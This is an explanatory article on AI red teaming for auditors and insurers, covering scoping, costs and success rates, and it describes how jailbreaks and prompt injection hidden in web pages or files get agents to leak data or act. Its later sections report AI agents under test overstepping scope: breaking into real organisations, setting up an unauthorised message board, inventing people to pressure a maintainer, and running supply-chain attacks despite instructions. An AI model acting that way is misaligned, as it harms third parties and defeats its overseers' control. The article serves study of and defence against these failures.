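# Red teaming in AI assurance and insurance: what it finds, how it is scoped and what it cannot establish

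## What is AI red teaming, and why do auditors and insurers want it?

AI red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail, in which people or programs act as adversaries. A tester might look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot to give instructions its rules forbid. Or the tester might try prompt injection, such as hiding an order in an email so that a system reading it drops its task and follows the order instead. Developers run such tests to find weaknesses before somebody else does.

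Auditors, regulators and insurers have a different interest in the results, because they have to decide whether a system is safe enough to certify, permit or cover. An incomplete list of weaknesses is still useful to an engineer, but an insurer has to worry about any that are missing.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice reached computing in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems as an attacker would. Less than a year after the release of ChatGPT in November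 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

Computer security also has penetration testing, in which authorised experts attack a system to find holes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, treats red teaming and penetration testing as virtually identical. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) instead follows an older security literature, in which a red team first models a particular adversary and then maps what that adversary could exploit. On this account, a red-team result always depends on a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, with what skill, access and effort, and to what end.

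### A loose definition

In 2023 a US executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues point out that this definition leaves open which flaws to look for, who does the testing and with what resources, and what happens to the findings.

The researchers found that red teaming varies widely in practice. They examined six exercises, on models that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking. In 20 of the papers, people did the work by hand. In 42, they had help from AI models, which typically wrote test cases or looked for errors in the output. Another 14 used search procedures that altered a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted a specific weak point, such as a step in the model's training. Some of the six exercises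 recruited members of the public, who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two ran for six or seven months before release. Some early work on one model was called red teaming but was closer to open-ended exploration of what the model could do.

Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Developers published specific examples of the findings in only three. Readers therefore learn very little from a bare statement that a company has red-teamed its model, since it could mean anything from half an hour of a volunteer's time to half a year of an expert team's work.

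Little has been settled since that survey. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and published its conclusions the following year. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, although CSET records some dissent. They also acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. People still confuse red teaming with capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do. If testers switch off a model's safeguards and ask it to write malware, they learn something about its abilities but not whether the safeguards would have held.

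Two later papers disagree about how central imitating an adversary is to red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is the defining feature, and that AI red teaming should therefore become a branch of cybersecurity. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI teams attacked an AI component and none of the cyber teams did, though a real attacker would target whichever part was weakest. Majumdar and colleagues think the adversarial view is already too narrow. They see red teaming as a collaborative exercise in questioning assumptions, and think it should begin before anything is built. ISO/IEC (2025), the partnership of two international standards bodies, registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, with definitions and terminology as the first item in its scope.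 A catalogue entry from March 2026 still showed the project at the registration stage.

### Other ways to examine an AI system

A hypothetical example helps distinguish red teaming from related methods. An online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as paying refunds, with little human supervision. The shop could have the agent examined in at least five ways.

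| Examination | What it involves | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A standard set of tasks, the same for every system, gives comparable scores | The shop compares how several models score on a public test of factual accuracy |
| Performance evaluation | Testers recreate the conditions expected in use, with no adversary, and count failures | Testers pose as honest customers and count the refunds that breach shop policy |
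| Red teaming | Testers act as adversaries | A tester invents a lost parcel and keeps pressing for money the shop does not owe |
| Chaos testing | Engineers introduce a fault on purpose and watch how the system copes | Engineers corrupt the delivery records that a second agent supplies, to see whether the refund agent notices |
| Audit | A qualified party checks records, systems and claims against a standard | An auditor checks whether staff approved every large refund, as the shop's rules require |

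The first four rows follow distinctions that Trout and colleagues draw. Performance evaluation is the easiest to confuse with red teaming, since both may consist of somebody typing messages to the agent and scoring its replies. In red teaming, though, that person plays an attacker rather than an ordinary user. In 2022 Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so a performance evaluation with ordinary questions is the natural way to learn how often such errors happen.

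A red team commonly reports an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a grader counts as successful. A 10% success rate does not mean that the agent mishandles 10% of its customers, because most customers are not attacking it.

An audit also differs in that it needs a standard to check the system against. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements set by a normative framework. A red team can work without such a framework, by looking for ways to cause trouble and recording the ones it finds. An auditor may well use that record as evidence, but Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier security writers that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because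 staff who expect a grade have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots that a red team most needs to hear about.

### What assurance adds

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated requirement. The shop manager's confidence in the refund agent does not count as evidence, because outsiders cannot check it. "The agent pays no refund without a matching order" is a more useful requirement than "the agent is safe" because somebody could test it.

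*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, with deep access to non-public information. Developers know their systems best but have a commercial interest in the result, while outsiders who may be free of that interest often lack the access needed to judge the risk. The audits would be graded on four assurance levels. At higher levels, auditors would take less on trust and verify more for themselves, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as honest error.

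Red teaming appeals to auditors because it tests safeguards that paperwork can only describe. If a document states that a filter blocks requests for other customers' data, a red team can attack the filter and see whether it blocks that attack. There is some evidence that outside testing is useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation identified safety issues that developers then addressed before launch. Such findings don't show how many issues the testers missed, so a red-team result is usually only part of the evidence in a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

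The quality of assurance providers is another concern. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body. They argue that insurers would be more careful customers because they pay when the assurance turns out to be wrong. The lead author works for an AI underwriting company and is therefore likely to favor this view, but insurers do have that incentive.

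### The insurance basics

An insurer takes on the risk of a policyholder's losses in exchange for a premium, a price paid in advance. Underwriting is the decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. The starting point for the price is the expected loss:

expected loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is how often losses occur, and severity is how large each one is. If thieves take one in fifty insured bicycles each year, and each bicycle costs $1,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000, or $20 per bicycle per year. The insurer has to charge more than that to cover its expenses and keep capital in reserve for bad years. Rare but very large losses require a bigger reserve than frequent small ones, even when the expected loss is the same.

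AI failures may affect many policyholders at once, whereas bicycles are usually stolen one at a time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

Many existing business insurance policies don't mention AI but may still have to pay for AI losses, which is known as silent cover. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the policyholder cannot be sure of being paid. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers have begun to write AI exclusions, which remove named risks from a policy. Since January 2026, a widely used set of American policy forms has included optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability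 cover. Affirmative cover states which AI losses the insurer will pay for. It is available with limits of up to $50 million, but it is expensive and often narrow.

Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of a badly informed insurer to attract bad risks. Suppose one business expects AI losses of $1,000 a year and another, more careless, expects $9,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge each of them $5,000. The careful business declines because the price is far above its expected loss. The careless one accepts, so the insurer collects $5,000 to cover an expected loss of $9,000. Raising the price doesn't solve the problem, because it drives away the most careful of the remaining customers.

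### Tests in place of a claims history

Insurers normally use past claims to tell good risks from bad and to estimate the frequency and severity of losses, but there are few claims involving AI agents. The record will grow, but it will also go out of date quickly, because last year's losses may come from systems no longer in use. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months, and policyholders keep changing their systems between renewals.

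Test results appeal to insurers because they are available before the first claim and concern the applicant's own system in its current version. Results for the specific system matter because similar systems can behave very differently. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of comparable ability and age, the results varied widely, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards. An industry-wide average would have hidden it. Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations in place of the missing data on loss frequency, and red teaming to indicate how severe the worst losses could be.

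CSET observes that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot guarantee that it has none, and that people often treat the result as a guarantee anyway.

### The refund agent in numbers

Some figures will make the online shop more useful. They are as invented as the shop itself.

- The refund agent handles 200,000 conversations a year.
- Of these, 200 are attacks.
- A wrongful refund costs the shop $2,000.
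- A mass leak of customer data costs it $2 million.

The shop hires a red team, which makes 300 independent attack attempts, meaning that each starts afresh and uses nothing learned from the others. If the testers had instead sent the agent 300 messages, each building on the last, that would have been a single campaign, which counts as one trial regardless of its length.

None of the 300 attempts succeeds, so the attack success rate is 0 out of 300. Testers call this a clean result, meaning they observed no failure during the test. The shop attaches the red team's report to its insurance application.

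## How is a red-team exercise scoped?

The red team's report on the refund agent gives a success count of 0 out of 300. An underwriter reading it will want to know what the testers attacked, how long they tried and what they would have counted as a success. Scoping means settling such points before the test starts.

The scope of a red-team exercise matters most when no attack succeeds, because the result then covers only the attempts that the scope allowed. A successful attack is informative however small the test, although *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it may be unclear how far behaviour in one setting carries over to others.

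### Phases and costs

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, divides an exercise into four phases. The organisers assemble a team and set its objectives. The team writes and runs attacks, then scores the outputs. Finally, the firm acts on the findings.

Ofcom estimates the effort a red-team exercise would take in a fictional case, where a social media service used mainly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images. The exercise tests whether the chatbot will generate eating disorder content. The team of twelve consists of a specialist in AI, a specialist in the harm and ten technologists. They write prompts by hand and use a language model to turn these into 10,000 variations. The exercise takes 143 person-days. Choosing the team, agreeing the scope and writing scenarios take 43 of these, running the attacks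 takes only 55, and analysis and the report take 45. The estimate excludes computing costs and the cost of fixing any problems found.

That is a lot of work for one kind of harm on one service, and the results wouldn't support any claim about fraud or hate speech. The figure of 10,000 prompts also overstates the coverage, because the variations probably miss any line of attack that the writers of the originals overlooked.

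Firms don't publish the full cost of their red-team exercises, but Ofcom collected some figures. OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour, which implies total fees of $50,000 to $200,000. Anthropic spent eight months collecting nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers at $15 to $20 an hour.

### The system and its version

Testers have to decide what counts as the system. A shop's refund agent, for example, includes a language model and its instructions, filters, customer data and tools. A red team can attack the model alone or the whole system. Ofcom found that firms that build a model into their own product often test the product themselves, regardless of what testing the model's developer has done. The developer can only guess how its many customers will use the model.

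If the testers attacked only the model, the shop cannot claim that its agent withstood the attacks. The shop's filters might stop some attacks that work on the bare model, and its tools might make new ones possible. When a report doesn't specify what the testers attacked, a cautious reader should assume that they attacked only the model.

The version matters for a similar reason. Ofcom warns that every adjustment changes the likelihood of harmful output, and recommends a fresh assessment after each major development. The shop can alter its agent by adding one line to the instructions, and the model's supplier may update the model without telling the shop. Unless the report lists the model release, the instructions and the filter settings, nobody can tell whether the agent that passed is the one now answering customers. Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with, because users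 can remove the safeguards and retrain the models into versions the red team never tested.

### The attacker

A threat model for the refund agent might describe the attacker as a dishonest customer with a few hours to spare, a criminal gang or a resentful employee. If the test is based on the customer, the shop can't use it to claim that the agent would withstand the gang. Without a stated threat model, the shop can report that certain prompts failed, but not which attackers would fail.

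Ofcom lists three common red-teaming scenarios: deliberate misuse, attempts to bypass filters, and ordinary use, in which testers ask innocent questions and check for harmful answers. Ordinary use has no adversary, so it belongs with performance evaluation. Counting all three together would lower the attack success rate, because the ordinary-use prompts are not attacks.

The testers' access should fit the threat model. With black-box access, they use the same chat window as a customer. With grey-box access, they also see some of the inner workings, such as the agent's instructions or filter rules. With white-box access, they also see the code and the model's internal parameters, and the client may switch off some safeguards. Testers with more access miss fewer faults. But an attack that depended on reading the filter rules doesn't show that a customer could do the same, and a clean result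 from the chat window is no evidence that the system would withstand an employee who has read them. Outsiders often get little access. Some developers prohibit independent testing, and Ofcom notes that testers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or facing legal action.

The skill testers need is harder to specify than the access they need. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid hackers for each way they found to make its AI features produce prohibited images. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's AI safety team who was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Other attacks need specialist knowledge. When the safety firm ActiveFence tested models for hate speech in Bengali, its prompts used the phrases of a particular nationalist movement. A team of English-speaking generalists would not have known those phrases, so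 their finding no failures would not support any claim about Bengali users. A report should therefore describe what the testers knew about the harm, as well as their technical credentials.

Time and budget also limit what testers can find. One expert complained to Ofcom that bad actors may spend hours on a single conversation, while testers often cannot. Automated tests are affected too, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that an AI agent's measured capability changes when it is allowed more computing. If the shop's testers gave up after ten minutes, the shop still doesn't know whether an attacker who persists for a week would succeed. If the report omits the budget, readers can't tell whether "300 attempts" means 300 one-line messages or 300 long conversations.

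### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement set out which systems, accounts and people the testers may attack, which methods they may use and when they must stop. The shop might give the testers a copy of its systems filled with invented customers, and forbid them to deceive real staff or touch the delivery company's website. These restrictions are sensible, but each one limits what the exercise can show. If staff are off limits, for example, the exercise cannot show whether they would spot a fraudster posing as a colleague.

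The law also restricts what a red team can test. Making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a red team cannot test for it by asking a model to produce it. Ofcom mentions a workaround from Thorn, a child-safety technology firm, which is to test separately whether the model can depict children and whether it can produce pornography. A model that can do both has the component capabilities, but the test does not show whether a filter would block the combination.

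If the permitted targets are not stated, the testers may avoid some routes to the shop's money out of caution, and the shop could not then claim that they had tried every route. The testers may also attack somebody who never agreed to take part.

### Failures, graders and findings

Before the test, the shop must decide what it will count as a failure. Money leaving the account is an obvious case, but the agent might also promise a refund without paying it, or offer a $5 voucher to end an argument. Readers need to know which of these count to interpret the report's attack success rate. Ofcom advises firms to define the harm with examples of what does and doesn't count, and to set in advance the rate above which they will call a model unsafe.

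Scoring replies only as safe or unsafe can hide why a reply was harmless. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from replies in which the model failed to recognise the request or produced something irrelevant. An irrelevant reply does no damage today, but it shows the model did not detect the danger, and a more capable successor might comply.

People or classifiers then have to apply the definition, and both make mistakes. One interviewee told Ofcom that reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours. One developer's classifier mistook pictures of belly buttons for sexual content, and an Ofcom study found that a popular hate speech detector misclassified 87% of the true hate speech in a test set. Suppose 1,000 attacks on a chatbot produce 100 hateful replies. The true attack success rate is 10%, but a grader with that miss rate would find only 13 of the replies,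 so the measured rate would be 1.3%, assuming no false alarms. Readers who don't know the grader's error rate cannot tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a robust system or a poor detector. The twelve people in Ofcom's fictional exercise also rely on classifiers, so even their 143 person-days of work could produce a misleading figure.

The last decision is what to do with the findings. Ofcom heard that firms sometimes skip repairs because they are eager to launch. According to one expert, they are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to expose, because ordinary users rarely persist that long. That is a poor reason to ignore it if the threat model includes a determined attacker. Repairs also don't always work. In 2023 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard produced as many false narratives as they had five months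 earlier, although both developers had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. The shop should therefore agree beforehand who will receive the findings, who can delay the launch and whether the testers will attack the repaired system. Without that retest, the shop can claim that it responded to the findings but not that it fixed the weaknesses.

### A scoping sheet for the refund agent

The shop could put all nine decisions on a single page.

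| Decision | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| System | The agent as customers meet it: model, instructions, filters, order records and payment tool |
| Version | The model release and instructions in use on 1 March; a change to either requires a new test |
| Threat model | A dishonest customer, working alone, who wants money or other people's data |
| Access and skill | The chat window and one past order; three testers who know retail fraud but have not seen the agent's instructions |
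| Time and budget | 300 separate attempts of up to 30 minutes each |
| Permitted targets | A copy of the shop's systems with invented customers; no live accounts, staff or outside firms; stop and telephone the shop if a real system responds |
| Failure | The payment tool sends money without a matching order, or the agent reveals another customer's details |
| Grading | The payment log settles refunds; two people read every conversation for leaked data |
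| Findings | The shop repairs and retests before launch, and the insurer receives the full report |

Now suppose the shop leaves out the copy of the payment tool because connecting it would take an extra week. The testers can still look for leaked data, because the order records remain in the test. But the agent cannot send money, so the testers are certain to find no wrongful payments.

The testers could count promises of refunds instead. This would be worth doing, since Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. But promises don't always match payments. The payment tool might block a refund that the model has approved, or it might pay a legitimate refund twice if the model sends the instruction twice. If the model never agreed to a wrongful refund in 300 attempts, the shop could report that result, but it could not claim from it that the agent pays no refund without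 a matching order, which is what the insurer wants to know.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and AISI disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations. Most of these exercises tested the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They raise the same scoping problems as red teaming, because an agent told to break into a system needs rules of engagement at least as much as a human tester does.

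Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside contractor. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet. Models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

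Both containment and scoping failed in these tests. Anthropic's later assessment confirms that no prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. In July, the company thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet, and it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The later assessment is less reassuring, because it adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search missed, and concludes that the models interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly.

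Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. Written rules of engagement therefore seem worth having, but they don't replace a barrier that works even when the model ignores them. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, added monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

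According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model altered the other company's internal systems. Paganini's (2026) *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reports that Irregular attributed the case to the same evaluation environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that Meta promised a full account of the breach, which it learned of only when Irregular notified it. It also reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar misconfiguration in a test involving Irregular. An insurer would recognise this as accumulation risk, because one contractor's mistake affected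 three clients.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The evaluators deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools, but isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. That isolation held, but in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

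This was mainly a failure of scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that the task had no permitted solution. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It is also introducing live monitoring. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs cannot all be counted as independent trials in the statistics.

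OpenAI had the most elaborate containment, a test environment that OpenAI (2026) described on 21 July as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. Its agents nevertheless compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. It is now building more isolated environments, restricting internet access further and spending more on monitoring. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that some insurers have begun to review the wording of their cyber policies.

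The choice of tasks contributed to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up. OpenAI concludes that a key driver of the behaviour was that the agents had no safe way to exit tasks that seemed impossible. A scoping sheet for an automated tester should therefore include instructions for what the tester should do when it cannot succeed.

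### Causes outside the prompt

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular was a failure of two organisations, and nobody could have found it by typing prompts into a model. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, objects more generally that red teaming as developers usually practise it can miss organisational failures. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events, and found that testers mostly look for flaws by prompting a finished system. They consider prompting valuable, but red teams in other fields also examine the organisation around a system, because accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger often grow out of routine practices.

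The Hugging Face incident supports them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the board's significance. A monitoring tool had also raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

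A wider scope can catch some of this. A red team could set off a false alarm and see whether anyone with the power to stop the test hears about it. At the shop, testers could submit fifty suspicious refund claims in an hour and time the fraud team's response. Such an exercise would show that a warning had not reached the right people, but not necessarily why. Finding out whether managers had discouraged interruptions would require interviewing staff and reading internal records, which is closer to an audit. Changing the scope also does not address another complaint from Singh and colleagues, that the public gets to test systems only after companies have built them.

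Investigations of an organisation also need a scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state theirs at the start of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, examined events from 26 June to 13 July, and disclosed that the company could redact material. A reader can rely on their account for how the agents behaved in that period. The dates exclude the warning signs in late May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

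## Which failures does red teaming find before they cause harm, and which does it miss?

Red teams are good at finding failures that they can provoke in a single session and recognise immediately. For example, a tester can tell that a chatbot has given instructions for a crime by reading its reply. Harm that builds up over weeks of friendly conversation is much harder to catch, and so is misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

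### Two broad sets of findings

Much of the public evidence about AI agents comes from a competition that Gray Swan, a company that makes red-teaming tools, ran with AISI between 8 March and 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a definition of success. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a shopping agent buy a gun, although the agent had information that its user was 14. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and could not see which model they were attacking. AI graders scored the attempts, and experts from AISI heard appeals that needed a closer look.

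The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour in the competition. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded by these totals, but the published attack success rate is 12.7% because it counts successes per user session, and one session could contain many attempts. An underwriter who compared one firm's rate per session with another's rate per attempt could prefer the weaker system. Neither rate is an estimate of how often criminals would succeed against a real business, because the competitors got instant feedback and did not risk arrest.

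*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's own red team, which carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The paper presents five cases in some detail but gives no overall failure rates, and Microsoft employees wrote it about their company's products. It is therefore more useful as evidence of what kinds of failure red teaming finds than of how often it finds them.

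### Forbidden content

Testers nearly always find a way to make a model produce forbidden content. In the Gray Swan competition, they succeeded in 8.9% of sessions. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from the UK's science and technology ministry, summarises two years of AISI tests in which testers found a way past the safeguards of every system.

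Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training can make such prompts harder to find, but it cannot eliminate them. An auditor therefore learns little from the fact that a jailbreak exists, and more from how much work it took to find.

Safeguards now take longer to break. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's rules in general rather than for a single request. DSIT reports that the time needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Attack methods have also improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

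A red team's findings also depend on which parts of the system it tests. One of the models Microsoft tested accepted both text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when the request was in text but often complied when the request was in an image, so a team that tested only text would have reported much better results.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI graders work well for hate speech, though Ofcom had less success with its detector. In medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, Bullwinkel's team had to bring in specialists, because neither the red team nor its AI graders could tell whether an answer was dangerous. Language was less of an obstacle than they expected, since a small Microsoft model whose later training was only in English also resisted jailbreaks in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. They don't claim that this holds for languages with less training data.

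Forbidden content is also the kind of failure whose repair developers can most easily check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, describes a fixed set of attacks that automated attackers had devised against earlier models. OpenAI reran these attacks on Astra, which refused at high rates. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the model could not simply have learned that attacker's methods.

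### Data leakage

Attackers in the competition could type instructions into the chat or hide them in a web page or log file, a technique called prompt injection. Hidden instructions succeeded far more often, with agents leaking confidential information in 29.8% of sessions, compared with 7.8% for direct attacks. In one successful attack, an assistant looked up another patient's medical records and disclosed them.

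The red team for the shop's refund agent worked through the chat window, as a dishonest customer would. If the agent also reads delivery notes from a courier, somebody could hide an instruction in one. The result of 0 out of 300 is not evidence about attacks through delivery notes.

Testers can recognise leaks through an agent's replies fairly easily if they know what is in the database. They can fill it with invented customers and search the conversations for those customers' names. Finding leaks through the surrounding software requires testers with different skills. In one Microsoft operation, the red team combined several weaknesses in a single product to run code that extracted private user data. No single weakness would have been enough, and testing the model alone would not have reached the data.

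In another Microsoft case, a video-processing service relied on outdated, ordinary software that an attacker could have used to reach the company's internal resources. Microsoft updated the software and isolated it from the network. The red team found the flaw only because its members looked for conventional security holes as well as bad answers. Even a skilled team could have missed it if it had only tried to jailbreak the model.

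### Unauthorised actions by agents

In the competition, hidden instructions led agents to take forbidden actions in 36.8% of sessions, compared with 4.2% for direct attacks. This is probably the paper's most important result for a business whose agent can spend money.

Afterwards, the organisers ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. Repetition can account for much of that rise. If each attack has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, a newcomer starting from scratch would do worse, but a criminal who copies a proven attack might do just as well.

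*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One template, with minor changes, got one Google model to break the rules on 58% of the behaviours, and models from Cohere and Meta on 33%. The paper therefore warns of correlated failures. An insurer would treat this as accumulation risk, because a portfolio spread across several developers is less diversified than it looks if one attack works on most of their models.

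In the competition, a model's general ability had little consistent relation to its resistance to attack, so the insurer could not rely on customers buying more capable models either. Giving models more time to reason helped one of them slightly and another hardly at all.

Newer models do much better on some of these tests. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share of attacks that succeed fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If the shop's 200 attacks a year were all of this kind and as difficult as OpenAI's, seven or eight would succeed each year at the older rate, compared with about two every five years at the newer one.

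That is a real improvement, though the test somewhat overstates the model's robustness because OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to evaluate it. An attacker using methods unfamiliar to Astra might succeed more often. A lower success rate also means that a red team needs many more attempts to see a single failure.

### Harmful advice over long conversations

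Long conversations are harder to red-team, and AI incidents have become more serious. Trout and colleagues observe that the most serious incidents in 2022 involved invented refund policies, while by 2025 they included wrongful-death suits.

Microsoft's red team has role-played users in distress, including a bereaved person, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. Each test ran over several exchanges. In practical terms, the team mainly learned that it needed a better definition of failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no failure rates, because they were still working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling an acceptable reply from a risky one.

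OpenAI has a related set of tests for self-harm and violence, using conversations in which a harmful intention typically becomes clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra over its predecessor, but warns that it built the conversations to be difficult, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

Such tests still miss a good deal. A tester who pretends to be lonely for an afternoon is a poor substitute for a lonely person who returns every evening for three months. AISI also reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, or how readily it flatters and agrees. A tester who asks neutral questions may therefore get sensible answers when a user asking about a theory they are attached to would not.

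A distressed user is also not an adversary, but Microsoft's red team includes distressed users in its threat models because it thinks harmful content is probably worse when someone comes across it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. Bullwinkel and colleagues rightly criticize most AI safety research for assuming a hostile user and overlooking accidents. A red team can find an alarming conversation, but it takes a performance evaluation to learn whether such conversations happen to one user in a hundred or one in a million.

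### Deception and overstepping of scope

In the failures described so far, the bad intentions or distress came from someone other than the system. An agent can also exceed its authority while doing what its user asked. AISI checked for this in Astra before the model's public release. It asked the agent to carry out a security test with a limited scope, and watched whether it would attack software outside that scope. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and used a simulated internet so that no attack could reach a real target.

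Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by corrupting software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also used invented identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

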